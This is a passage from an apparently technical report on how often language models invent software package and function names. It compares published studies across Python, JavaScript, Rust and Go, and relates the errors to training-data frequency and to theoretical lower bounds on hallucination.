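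Other studies also suggest that the date is not the whole explanation. Krishna and colleagues, who collected names from code, found lower average rates in JavaScript than in Python as early as January 2025. Djire and colleagues, who asked for recommendations in 2026, found higher rates in JavaScript for four models, lower rates for three and equal rates for one.

Mismatches between import names and package names are a less likely explanation for Python's higher rate in 2026. Churilov removed the mismatches he could identify, but his table covers only about 1,157 common import names, so some correct Python imports probably still count as inventions. The mismatches he removed had added roughly one percentage point to the Python rates. To account for the whole gap between the languages, the remaining mismatches would have to be about two and a half to four times as numerous as those he removed.

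### Rust, Ruby and Go

Small models invent packages more often in less widely used languages. On average, the eight models tested by Djire and colleagues invented 22 percent of their packages in Python, 23 percent in JavaScript, 35 percent in Ruby and 38 percent in Rust. Krishna and colleagues suggest that models may have seen less Rust code in training, but the composition of the training data is not public. Rates in Ruby and Rust also vary widely between models. Gemma 3 4B invented 18.5 percent of its Rust packages, less than a third of the rate for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

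Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) got different results in a larger survey of Rust, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*. They gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, and classified 22.23 percent of the 48,494 references to crates (Rust packages) as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, at 16.18 percent, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, at 26.90 percent. Neither model size nor temperature had a clear effect. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was 20.41 percent with half a billion parameters and 20.07 percent with 32 billion.

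The counting method probably accounts for much of this rate. About 45 percent of the flagged names were real modules (parts of a crate or of Rust's standard library) that the method counted as separate crates. Zheng and colleagues interpret these as mistakes by models that confuse modules with crates, but some may be correct code. The most common flagged name was `thread`. A valid program can load the standard module with `use std::thread` and then call `thread::spawn`, and the rule for extracting names could count the second line as a reference to a crate called `thread`.

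Five of the ten most common names, such as `thashset` and `ttcplistener`, look like standard Rust types with an extra "t" in front, perhaps from a tab character written as `\t`. Such errors would affect every model and could hide real differences between them. Leaving out the 45 percent would lower the overall rate to about 12 or 13 percent.

**Go and quantized models.** In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how quantization affects commands that install Go packages. They ran five Qwen models at full precision and with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, which take up less memory. The table shows the results for three of the models on prompts based on Stack Overflow questions.

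| Model size | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.6% | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.5B | 46.2% | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| 7B | 34.0% | 34.1% | 10.2% |

The 8-bit versions were close to the originals. The 4-bit versions of the two smaller models were much worse, and almost every package the smallest one named was invented.

The 7B model seems to improve with 4-bit weights, but it also generated far fewer package names, 1,655 instead of 4,185. On the other two sets of prompts, its 4-bit version had higher rates than its 8-bit version, 80 percent against 70 percent on one and 60 percent against 51 percent on the other.

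Haque and colleagues counted a package as real if its web address responded, a rough test. They acknowledge that Go can sometimes install a package whose address does not respond. The test can also accept a name that isn't a real package, as it did with the placeholder text `your package name`. The comparison between precisions is more reliable than the rates themselves because they applied the same test to every version.

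Quantization may have contributed to the high open-model rates of 2024, but the size of its effect in Python and JavaScript is unknown because neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Haque and colleagues compared full-precision and quantized models in those languages. Spracklen and colleagues chose a quantization method that they describe as having a negligible effect on accuracy, and Haque and colleagues used a different one.

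### Comparing the studies

The units, prompts and counting methods differ so much that only a few of these rates belong side by side.

| Study | Date | Models | Languages | Unit | Rate | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 2024 | 3 commercial, 13 open | Python, JavaScript | References | 5.2% commercial, 21.7% open | Roughly, with Churilov |
| Krishna and colleagues | January 2025 | 11, mostly open | JavaScript, Python, Rust | Answers | 14.7%, 23.1%, 24.7% | No: different unit, harder prompts |
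| Haque and colleagues | December 2025 | 5 sizes of Qwen | Go | References in install commands | 34.0% for the 7B model at full precision, Stack Overflow prompts | No: tests web addresses |
| Zheng and colleagues | June 2026 | 6 in the main test | Rust | References | 22.2% | No: includes real modules |
| Djire and colleagues | August 2026 | 8 small open models | Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Rust | References in recommended lists | 16.1–47.9% | Only loosely, with Spracklen |
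| Churilov | November 2026 | 5 leading models | Python, JavaScript | References | 3.6–5.0% | Roughly, with Spracklen |

The same model can have very different rates in two studies that use the same unit. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B invented 13.6 percent of its Python packages in Spracklen's survey and 35.6 percent in Djire and colleagues' study. Temperature doesn't explain the gap, because greedy decoding raised the second figure to 44.3 percent. A difference of a few points between studies is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

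Churilov's replication allows the closest comparison over time because it reuses Spracklen's prompts. Reusing them is also a weakness, because they have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have seen them in training. That would make the 2026 rates look too low. Churilov did not test the models on new prompts.

The models' settings could have raised the error rates. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and he did not use extended thinking with either Claude model. He did not test whether more reasoning would have reduced the errors. None of the models had tools, so the results do not apply to agents that can look up package names.

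It is also somewhat unclear which DeepSeek model he tested. He requested it by a general name that the company can assign to different versions. The name officially referred to V3.2 at the time, but some responses from the same period were labeled `deepseek-v4-flash`, a newer model.

Churilov's comparison covers models released up to March 2026. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open models, including Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M3 from 2026, but in their package prompts they asked for packages that did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted the false name in all 22 of these prompts for JavaScript and Rust, but invented only 4.8 percent of its package references in Churilov's test.

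## The theory linking rare training examples to invented facts

One suggested reason for the high rates of invented packages in Rust is that models saw less Rust code in training. A mathematical theory published in 2023 gives a more general reason to expect errors on rare material. For certain kinds of fact, it sets a minimum error rate based on the share of training examples that appear only once. Its standard examples are facts like birthdays, and package names only partly fit the theory.

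### The long tail of package use

Developers use a few packages often and most packages rarely, a pattern known as a long tail. In Python posts on Stack Overflow, 0.4 percent of the libraries account for half of all imports, and 7 percent for 90 percent, according to *The Dynamics of Innovation in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024). *So Much in So Little* (2022) found that 54.6 percent of the libraries used by 7,132 Python projects occurred in only one project, and 89.3 percent in ten or fewer.

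These last two figures count each library once, however many projects use it. The theory requires the singleton rate instead, which is the number of names seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. This rate is usually much lower. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) found 18,466 PyPI packages in 798,669 Python files, and 5,303 of them occurred in a single file. Those 5,303 are 28.7 percent of the packages, but they would be only 0.7 percent of the observations if the files used an average of one PyPI package each, and less if they used more.

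### The Good–Turing estimate

The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much a sample has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ names seen exactly once ÷ total observations

Suppose a sample of code contains 10,000 package mentions, and 1,200 of those mentions are of packages that appear only once. The chance that the next mention will be of a package not yet in the sample is then about 1,200 ÷ 10,000, or 12 percent.

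We can see why by removing one mention at random and checking whether its name still occurs among the other 9,999. A name that occurs twice or more will still be there, so the name will be missing only if the mention was one of the 1,200 singletons, which happens 12 percent of the time. The next mention will come from the same source as the removed one, so its name has about the same chance of being new.

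The estimate's typical error is on the order of one divided by the square root of the sample size, or about one percentage point here. The method assumes that observations are independent, which is not true of code because developers copy whole files from each other. Companies also remove duplicates from their training data, which can turn a repeated name into one that appears only once.

### A minimum rate of false statements

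Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove that some models must produce false statements at a certain rate. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977, which a model can learn only from text that mentions it. By contrast, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can answer sums it has never seen.

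The proof makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each training document is an independent draw from a source that does not change. It contains at most one fact, and no false ones.
- Plausible false statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and equally likely to turn up in future text. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

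The result also depends on calibration, which here concerns whole statements rather than tokens. A model is calibrated if, when all possible statements are grouped by the probability it gives them, each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text. Miscalibration measures how far the shares differ.

In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99 percent of possible training sets, where n is the number of training documents:

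hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The argument has four steps, shown here with the 12 percent from the example above:

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, facts missing from the training data make up about 12 percent of future text.
2. A calibrated model therefore gives about 12 percent of its probability to statements it has not seen. If it gave them less, it would have to give familiar statements more than their share of real text.
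3. The model has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false.
4. Nearly all of the 12 percent therefore goes to false statements.

The terms subtracted in the formula allow for imperfect calibration, for the few unseen statements that happen to be true, and for sampling error. Their size depends heavily on the situation. The table assumes perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 12 percent:

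| Training mentions | False names per real name | Calculation | Minimum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 12 − 0.3 − 7 | 4.7% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 12 − 0.3 − 0.07 | 11.6% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 12 − 30 − 0.07 | None |

In the last row the calculation gives a negative number, so the bound provides no information.

No general proof could raise the minimum hallucination rate for calibrated models much above the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that picks a random unseen statement 12 percent of the time and a memorised fact otherwise. It would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 12 percent of the time. A program that only repeated its training data would never hallucinate under these assumptions, but it would be miscalibrated because it would assign no probability to the 12 percent of future text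 that is new.

The proof relies heavily on regularity. *Innovation* (2026) points out that if some unseen facts can be more common than others, the error term grows with the number of training documents, so the bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough.

### Generating text and recognising valid text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They start from the idea that generating only valid text is at least as hard as recognising valid text, so a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will generate errors.

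To make this precise, they define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test by accepting a statement if its probability is higher than 1 ÷ (number of possible errors), and rejecting it otherwise. The model's rate of errors when it generates text then satisfies:

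generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the shares of real and generated text that the classifier accepts. It is a weaker measure of miscalibration than Kalai and Vempala's because it uses only one cutoff.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to errors in generation. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, some real text falls below the cutoff. When δ is small, about the same share of the model's own output must also fall below the cutoff. There are too few valid statements to make up that share at such low probabilities, so most of it consists of errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the test.

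Pretraining tends to make δ small. Its objective penalises a model for giving low probability to real text. If the accepted statements made up a larger share of real text than of the model's output, raising all their probabilities together would reduce the penalty. In a well-trained model, training has already made such simple improvements.

For arbitrary facts, this approach gives much the same minimum as before, but it defines a singleton as a question that the training data answers exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The result is useful only for large training sets, because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is 90 percentage points for 10,000 examples and half a point for a billion.

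Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise returns "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is not calibrated, because it returns "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models that imitate their data. Later training can change how often a model abstains, although grading that rewards guessing discourages abstaining.

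### Experiments that control frequency

The bound is difficult to check on a commercial model because its training data is private and its calibration over whole statements is hard to measure. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) created small training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared.

The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, all taken from the film database IMDb. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 more. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 percent.

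A rate of 50 percent is well below the singleton rate, but it is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied between models and datasets, so they use the bound to predict the direction of the effect rather than the exact rate.

These errors also show how a model can combine parts of true facts into a false one, much as in `react-codeshift`. A bigram model predicts the genre from the director's name alone, so it can give one film the genre of another by the same director.

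Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent, and lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations. To test whether deliberate miscalibration would help, they used data with a singleton rate of 27.65 percent and repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last third of training. This reduced hallucinations by roughly 40 percent in the smallest T5 model, while its accuracy on direct questions leveled off.

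Late repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. The 40 percent figure is therefore not a general estimate of repetition's effect.

Miao and Kearns suggest that when repetition reduces errors, it does so by making the model more confident about a few true facts, which it then generates more often. Such a model makes fewer errors by sticking to familiar facts, without learning more of them. The GPT models in the 2024 package survey fit this pattern, since they used a narrower range of packages and invented packages at lower rates.

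However, miscalibration does not always reduce hallucinations, because it lowers only their theoretical minimum rate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence a model, increases hallucinations.

### Frequency and question answering

The first large measurements on real training data used factual questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25 percent with about 10 such documents to over 55 percent with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, they removed the matching documents for a sample of questions and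 retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Three models, the smallest with 6 billion parameters and the largest the much bigger GPT-3, scored 15 to 19 percent on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, out of 14,000 in total. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

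Newer models have learned many more rare facts, but they still have trouble recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original text that led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, without extended reasoning, were:

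| Wikipedia pages | Facts encoded | Encoded facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |

Letting the model reason before answering raised recall by 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 points for the popular ones. So frequency still predicts errors, but absence from the training data is no longer the main reason for them.

Frequency also matters for facts that appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala argued that their bound does not explain invented academic references, because publishers and authors advertise each paper in many places. They suggested limited model capacity as one possible cause. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who wrote particular papers and found fewer invented authors for papers with more citations, across models and disciplines. It attributes this to training reinforcing frequent facts more.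 *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that models learn a fact only above a threshold frequency, and that this threshold has a power-law relationship with model size. A fact seen several times could therefore still be too rare for a particular model to learn.

### Rare names and rare uses

Like academic references, package names may appear several times even if few people use the package, because a published package usually has a registry page, a code repository and some documentation. In the sample of 798,669 Python files, the singleton rate was probably below 1 percent. A minimum below 1 percent is consistent with the 3.6 to 5.0 percent measured for the leading models of 2026, but explains little of that rate. The comparison is rough because those files are not any model's training set and the tests used prompts.

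The bound could be much higher for facts about which package suits a particular task. Lists of dependencies repeat a package's name without explaining what it does. A library for reading files from an old laboratory instrument might appear in 50 such lists but in only one description. The link between the task and the library's name would then be a singleton, even though the name itself is not. Nobody has published a singleton rate for such links.

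Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that a model's accuracy on a question depends more on how often the subject and answer appear together in the training data than on how often either appears alone. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy.

The direction of the question may also make package names harder to recall. Documentation usually names a package and then explains what it does, whereas a user describes a task and needs the name. Calderon and colleagues call a question reversed if it asks for whatever came first in the source text. In their tests, GPT-5 recalled 74 percent of encoded facts when the question was reversed and 82.9 percent when it was not. They did not test package names, but the same problem could arise there.

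Package names also violate the regularity assumption. piwheels counted 6,898 names on PyPI that end in `-client`, 6,315 in `-sdk` and 6,099 in `-cli`. An unseen name that combines a company's name with `-sdk` is much more likely to exist than a random string of letters. A model can therefore guess some real names without having seen them, which the basic theory rules out.

Kalai and Vempala's version of the bound for such cases multiplies the third term by r, a limit on how much more likely the most plausible unseen statement is than the average one. With 100,000 false names for every real one, that term is 0.3 percentage points when r is 1 and 30 points when r is 100. Subtracting 30 points from a singleton rate of 12 percent would make the lower bound negative, so it would no longer imply any minimum rate of invented names.

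The assumption of error-free training data also fails. The same study of Python files extracted 39,841 different package names, of which 21,373 were not on PyPI. Many of the missing names probably refer to modules that belong to a single project and work there. Training data made up of such files still contains thousands of imports that nobody else can install by name.

### Memorising the registry

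A package registry is finite, so a model could in principle memorise every name in it and not have to guess which ones exist. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculated how much memory this requires when true facts are rare among plausible ones. A model that recognises every true fact and wrongly accepts a share q of the false ones needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per true fact.

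A model would need about 10 bits per name to recognize PyPI's roughly 700,000 names while accepting one false name in a thousand. That is less than one megabyte in total, which large models have room for. However, if there were a billion plausible false names, the model would still accept a million of them, more than the number of real packages. Guo and Li also argue that the memory a model devotes to a set of random facts can be far smaller than its total capacity, because training favours general patterns that are useful more often.

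Guo and Li prove that, when memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual measure of training error gives all true facts and some false statements the same high confidence, and gives the other false statements none. A model following this strategy would not express moderate doubt about every uncertain name. Guo and Li also trained small models on 15,145 random strings and found that some false strings similarly received as much confidence as true ones.

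They also fine-tuned a language model to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Each publisher has its own ISBN prefixes, so ISBNs are partly regular, as package names are. The false ISBNs followed the same prefix patterns as the real ones. In both cases, the model used 14 to 22 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rate, so the patterns gave it no clear advantage. Naming patterns may likewise help a model reject gibberish without helping it distinguish `react-codeshift` from `react-codemod`.

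### Predicting the rate but not the name

For packages, the theory predicts the most errors on tasks whose right package appears in the training data once or not at all. Adding more code that uses NumPy would lower the singleton rate and perhaps the average error rate, but it would not help with those tasks. The theory also predicts that a model will invent fewer packages if it can decline to answer or avoid the dependency. Testing the effect of frequency requires counting how often packages appear in code, which Wikipedia page views and citations don't measure.

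The theory does not predict which wrong name will appear. The Good–Turing estimate gives the combined probability of all unseen names, and under regularity those names are interchangeable. If models chose among millions of false names this way, they would almost never invent the same one twice. Yet Churilov's five models shared about 100 invented names, even after he excluded the correct imports.

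Frequency may also affect which wrong answer a model gives. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes mathematically how a model can choose a pairing that is common in its training data over the correct one, even when the prompt favours the correct one. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a similar idea with 100 fictional people, arranged in pairs, who each appeared in 40 training sentences. Varying only how often each person appeared with particular keywords changed which member of a pair the model later preferred as an answer. Both papers deal with a choice between existing candidates, but a name such as `react-codeshift` had no training frequency until a model wrote it.

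## Does training frequency predict failure in code?

Code models fail far more often on functions that are rare in public code than on common ones. The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 test of functions that control cloud services. For packages, no known study has compared a model's errors with how often each package appears in training code, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

### Rare functions in cloud services

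*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 short Python tasks. Each task requires one call to a function from AWS or Azure, the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. The prompt contains the necessary imports and variables, then a comment describing what the next line should do, and stops just before the function's name. One comment asks for the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment" in Azure. The right function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, but Google's CodeGemma-7B wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist.

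Jain and colleagues estimated training frequency using The Stack v2, a large open collection of code for training models. They counted how often each function's name appeared in a definition or a call in files related to AWS or Azure. They classed functions with up to 10 occurrences as low frequency, 11 to 100 as medium and 101 or more as high.

An answer passed if its call matched the function's signature, the list of arguments the function requires or accepts. The models used greedy decoding. The table shows the share of valid calls for five of the 12 models.

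| Model | High (101 or more) | Medium (11–100) | Low (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02% | 22.67% | 5.24% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |

All 12 models did worse on medium-frequency functions than on high-frequency ones, and worst on low-frequency ones. The gap is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4o succeeded on 192 of the 205 tasks with high-frequency functions (94 percent), but on only 103 of the 267 with low-frequency ones (39 percent). It had this gap even though it solved 90.2 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of general coding ability.

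The StarCoder2 results are especially useful because those models were trained on The Stack v2, so the counts describe their own training data. GPT-4o's training data is private, so the counts are only an estimate for that model.

More capable models seem to need fewer examples. StarCoder2-3B's largest drop in performance was between high- and medium-frequency functions (47 points), while GPT-4o's was between medium and low (40 points). In all four families with several sizes, the largest model's advantage over the smallest was greatest on medium-frequency functions. This fits the earlier finding that a model learns a fact only if it appears often enough in the training data, with a threshold that depends on the model's size.

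Of GPT-4o's failures on rare functions, 53 percent were calls to functions that do not exist, 34 percent used the right function with the wrong arguments, and 13 percent used a real function that did not do what the task required. GPT-4o therefore invented a function in about 33 percent of all low-frequency tasks. It failed in any way on only 6.3 percent of the tasks with common functions, so it invented functions at least five times as often when the right one was rare.

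These results are from 2024, and no known study has repeated the test on 2026 models. Newer models have learned many more rare facts, as the Wikipedia tests of Gemini 3 Pro showed, but they still recalled them less reliably than popular ones. The gap for cloud functions may therefore have narrowed without disappearing.

The benchmark also doesn't test which package a model chooses, because the prompt already contains the import lines. A particular Azure operation usually requires one particular function. Many other tasks can be done with any of several packages, and a model trained on few examples of the best one can use another or write the code itself. Rarity could therefore have a smaller effect on invented packages than on invented functions.

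### Functions from private projects

A function that exists only in one company's software is an extreme case, since its name is probably absent from the training data of models built outside the company. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, collected 100 calls to third-party libraries and 100 calls to project-specific functions from an internal project at Huawei. They gave the surrounding code to four small models, two Code Llama and two DeepSeek-Coder. On average, 12.75 percent of the third-party calls contained a hallucination, compared with 85.25 percent of the project-specific ones.

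Chen and colleagues say the rate is low for third-party functions because these functions appear often in training data, but they did not count occurrences. Their sample is small and comes from one project, and they also classify the misuse of real functions as hallucination. Even so, a difference of more than 70 points is hard to explain by chance.

Unfamiliar names explain only part of the failures. When the prompt listed valid functions, the rate for project-specific calls still averaged about 44 percent. A small model may fail to pick the right function from a list, or it may follow a familiar naming pattern instead.

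One of their examples, from a Java program, shows how such a pattern can mislead a model. Its `Reaction` class has the functions `setReact` and `willReact`. The correct function was `willReact`, but CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact`, even though the prompt included a similar piece of code from the same project. The invented name follows a very common Java convention of pairing a `set` function with a `get` function.

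### Newer topics

Older packages and topics have had more time to accumulate tutorials, questions and example programs. If training frequency matters, models should make more mistakes on newer ones.

Spracklen and colleagues divided their prompts into a recent set, from 2023, and an older set. They report that all 16 models invented more Python packages on the recent set, with rates about 10 percent higher on average. They state the opposite in one sentence, but this appears to be a slip, because they report worse results for recent topics in both the next paragraph and the summary.

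The newer models Churilov tested on the same prompts show the same pattern. The table gives the mention-level rates for all five models together.

| Source of the prompts | Before 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Package descriptions | 4.79% | 5.44% |

Each of the five models had a higher rate on the 2023 prompts from both sources. In the 2024 study, some of the recent topics may have appeared after the models' training data ended. That probably doesn't explain the 2026 results, because the models tested there came out well over a year after the end of 2023. Their training data probably covered the newer topics, but less often than the older ones.

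The two sets of prompts also differ in more than age. Spracklen and colleagues took the most upvoted questions from each period. The most upvoted questions of all time probably include many basic ones that need no unusual package, while those from a single year may be more specialised.

For packages, they removed duplicates, so the recent set contained packages that had become more popular during 2023 and left out those that had been among the most downloaded for years. The recent set's higher rate could be due to the packages' age, their lower popularity or both.

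A function's release date is also an imperfect guide to whether a model can use it. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of recently added functions, includes some released before a model's nominal cutoff because the model still performed poorly on them.

When a package changes quickly, the most common answer in the training data can be out of date. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 programs that models had written with LangChain and similar frameworks, and found 228 import-related errors in 84 of them. The most common error, with 93 cases, was using the wrong path to import something that exists elsewhere. Only 28 errors were invented imports.

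In another example from the same study, GPT-5.2 tried to load a PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, but LangChain had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. LangChain is a well-known library, and a large amount of training text about its earlier versions could make this error more likely, because the old path would appear more often than the new one. How often a library appears in training data is therefore a poor predictor of failure when most of the examples are out of date.

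Majdoub and colleagues did not test stable libraries for comparison, so the 84 percent figure does not measure how much rapid change adds to the error rate.

### Errors on popular packages

Models invent packages even when prompts are based on popular ones, which contradicts the simple frequency explanation that they do so only when the right package is obscure. On prompts that Spracklen and colleagues built from heavily downloaded packages, even GPT-4 Turbo invented some of its Python package references, and CodeLlama 7B invented 21.51 percent of its references. Djire and colleagues used only the 1,000 most popular packages in each registry, yet every small model they tested invented at least 16 percent of the packages it named.

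Neither study rules out a more careful version of the explanation. An answer can name several packages, and the invented one may have nothing to do with the popular package the prompt was based on. A package with many downloads may also rarely appear with that task in the training data. Neither study reports whether errors increased as the source packages became less popular.

A prompt's wording can also encourage an error. One prompt in Spracklen and colleagues' study asks for a rate limiter for Flask, a Python web framework, "using the 'limiter' library". Llama 2 wrote the prompt from a package description, probably that of Flask-Limiter. A model that follows the prompt literally might name `limiter`, however often the correct name appeared in its training data.

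In the 2026 study, models invented packages more often when given prompts based on package descriptions than when given Stack Overflow questions. Churilov suggests this is because artificial prompts differ more from the text that models trained on. The 2024 study found the opposite ranking, possibly because its methods differed, so neither result is good evidence about training frequency.

Almost none of the invented names come from packages that once existed and were later deleted. Spracklen and colleagues found that deleted packages made up only 0.17 percent of the 76,489 different names that the models invented for Python.

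The test could have missed packages that disappeared before 2020, but they would have to be hundreds of times as numerous among the invented names to change the conclusion.

Models occasionally name deleted packages. Churilov found that models had named 15 npm packages withdrawn by their owners, 14 of them before the models wrote their answers. This count excludes the names that had once hosted malware.

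### Models that name fewer packages

If models are most reliable with common packages, those that keep to a small set of them should invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues found that models that used a wider variety of packages tended to invent more, which appears to support this. They suggest that code models should use a smaller list of well-known packages.

Part of this relationship may come from how packages were counted. The number of distinct packages seems to include invented ones, which raise it quickly because each appeared only about twice on average. A model that invents more names will therefore have a higher count, even if it uses the same real packages as other models. Counting only real packages would give a better test.

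The total number of packages a model names, including repeats, is a poor predictor of its error rate. In Python, Mistral 7B named about half as many packages as GPT-4 Turbo but had nearly six times the error rate. Among the eight small models that Djire and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B named the fewest packages, 9,102, yet had the second-highest error rate. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had the highest, named 100,896.

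*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that commercial models used a wider variety of Python libraries than open models, which kept returning to the same core ones. Its tasks and counting methods differed from those of Spracklen and colleagues, but the result makes it harder to attribute the commercial models' lower rates of invented packages to caution in choosing packages.

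The same study found that every model's three most-used libraries were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, and that models sometimes used common libraries that did not suit the task. Several models imported NumPy or pandas for a distributed computing project, and Qwen-2.5-Coder imported TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, for a database project.

These choices suggest that when a model does not know the right package, it may choose a common but unsuitable one instead of inventing a name. A registry lookup would count that answer as correct, so rarity could cause many failures that do not appear in the rate of invented packages.

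### Other possible causes

Rare functions and packages differ from common ones in other ways, which could account for some of the apparent effect of frequency.

**Complexity.** A specialised function may be harder to call correctly than a common one. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing functions so that the number of required arguments had a similar range in each frequency band. The comparisons between prompts about recent and older packages have no such control.

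A model could work out some function names from the prompt. For the comment "Add a user to an IAM group" (IAM is Amazon's system for managing access), the correct function is `add_user_to_group`. This function is high-frequency, but a model might guess its name without having seen it. The rare function `send_dtmf_tones` is just as easy to guess from the comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call".

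Successful guesses on rare functions would make the effect of frequency look smaller than it is. But if common functions tend to have more predictable names, the effect would look larger. Jain and colleagues did not measure how predictable the names were, so the direction of the error is unknown.

The low-frequency band includes both recently released functions and older ones that few people use. A model can't learn a function that is too new to appear in its training data, even if the function later becomes popular. Comparing old and new functions with the same count would help separate the effect of newness from that of low use.

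Model size predicts errors less consistently for packages than for cloud functions. Zheng and colleagues found that size had no effect on invented Rust packages, and suggest that models may have seen too little Rust code to benefit from more parameters. The cloud function results are evidence against a general rule that larger models do no better on code they have rarely seen, since DeepSeekCoder-33B scored almost 30 points higher than the 1.3B version on rare functions. Errors in counting the invented Rust packages may also have hidden an effect of size.

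An experiment that changes the training data would best separate frequency from these other causes. Kandpal and colleagues did this for factual questions, but no known study has done it for packages. CloudAPIBench offers weaker evidence, because adding documentation to the prompt raised success on rare functions, and the models were less confident about the calls they got wrong.

### Measuring how common a package is

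Most developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate training frequency indirectly. Each of the usual measures has a weakness.

| Measure | Used by | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Spracklen and colleagues | Automated systems repeatedly install packages that people rarely write about |
| Dependent projects | *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* | A list of dependencies does not explain what a package does |
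| GitHub stars | *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* | A star records interest, not use in code |
| Occurrences in open code | Jain and colleagues | The model may have trained on different data |
| Amount of code in a language | Zheng and colleagues | It does not distinguish between packages |

A package's dependent projects are the other programs or packages that require it. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) counted these along with GitHub stars and forks (a fork is a copy of a project made by another developer). The median recommended library had between 1,292 and 1,682 forks, depending on the model, so the typical recommendation was well known. These figures describe the packages that models chose, but they don't measure how often the models failed when the right package was obscure.

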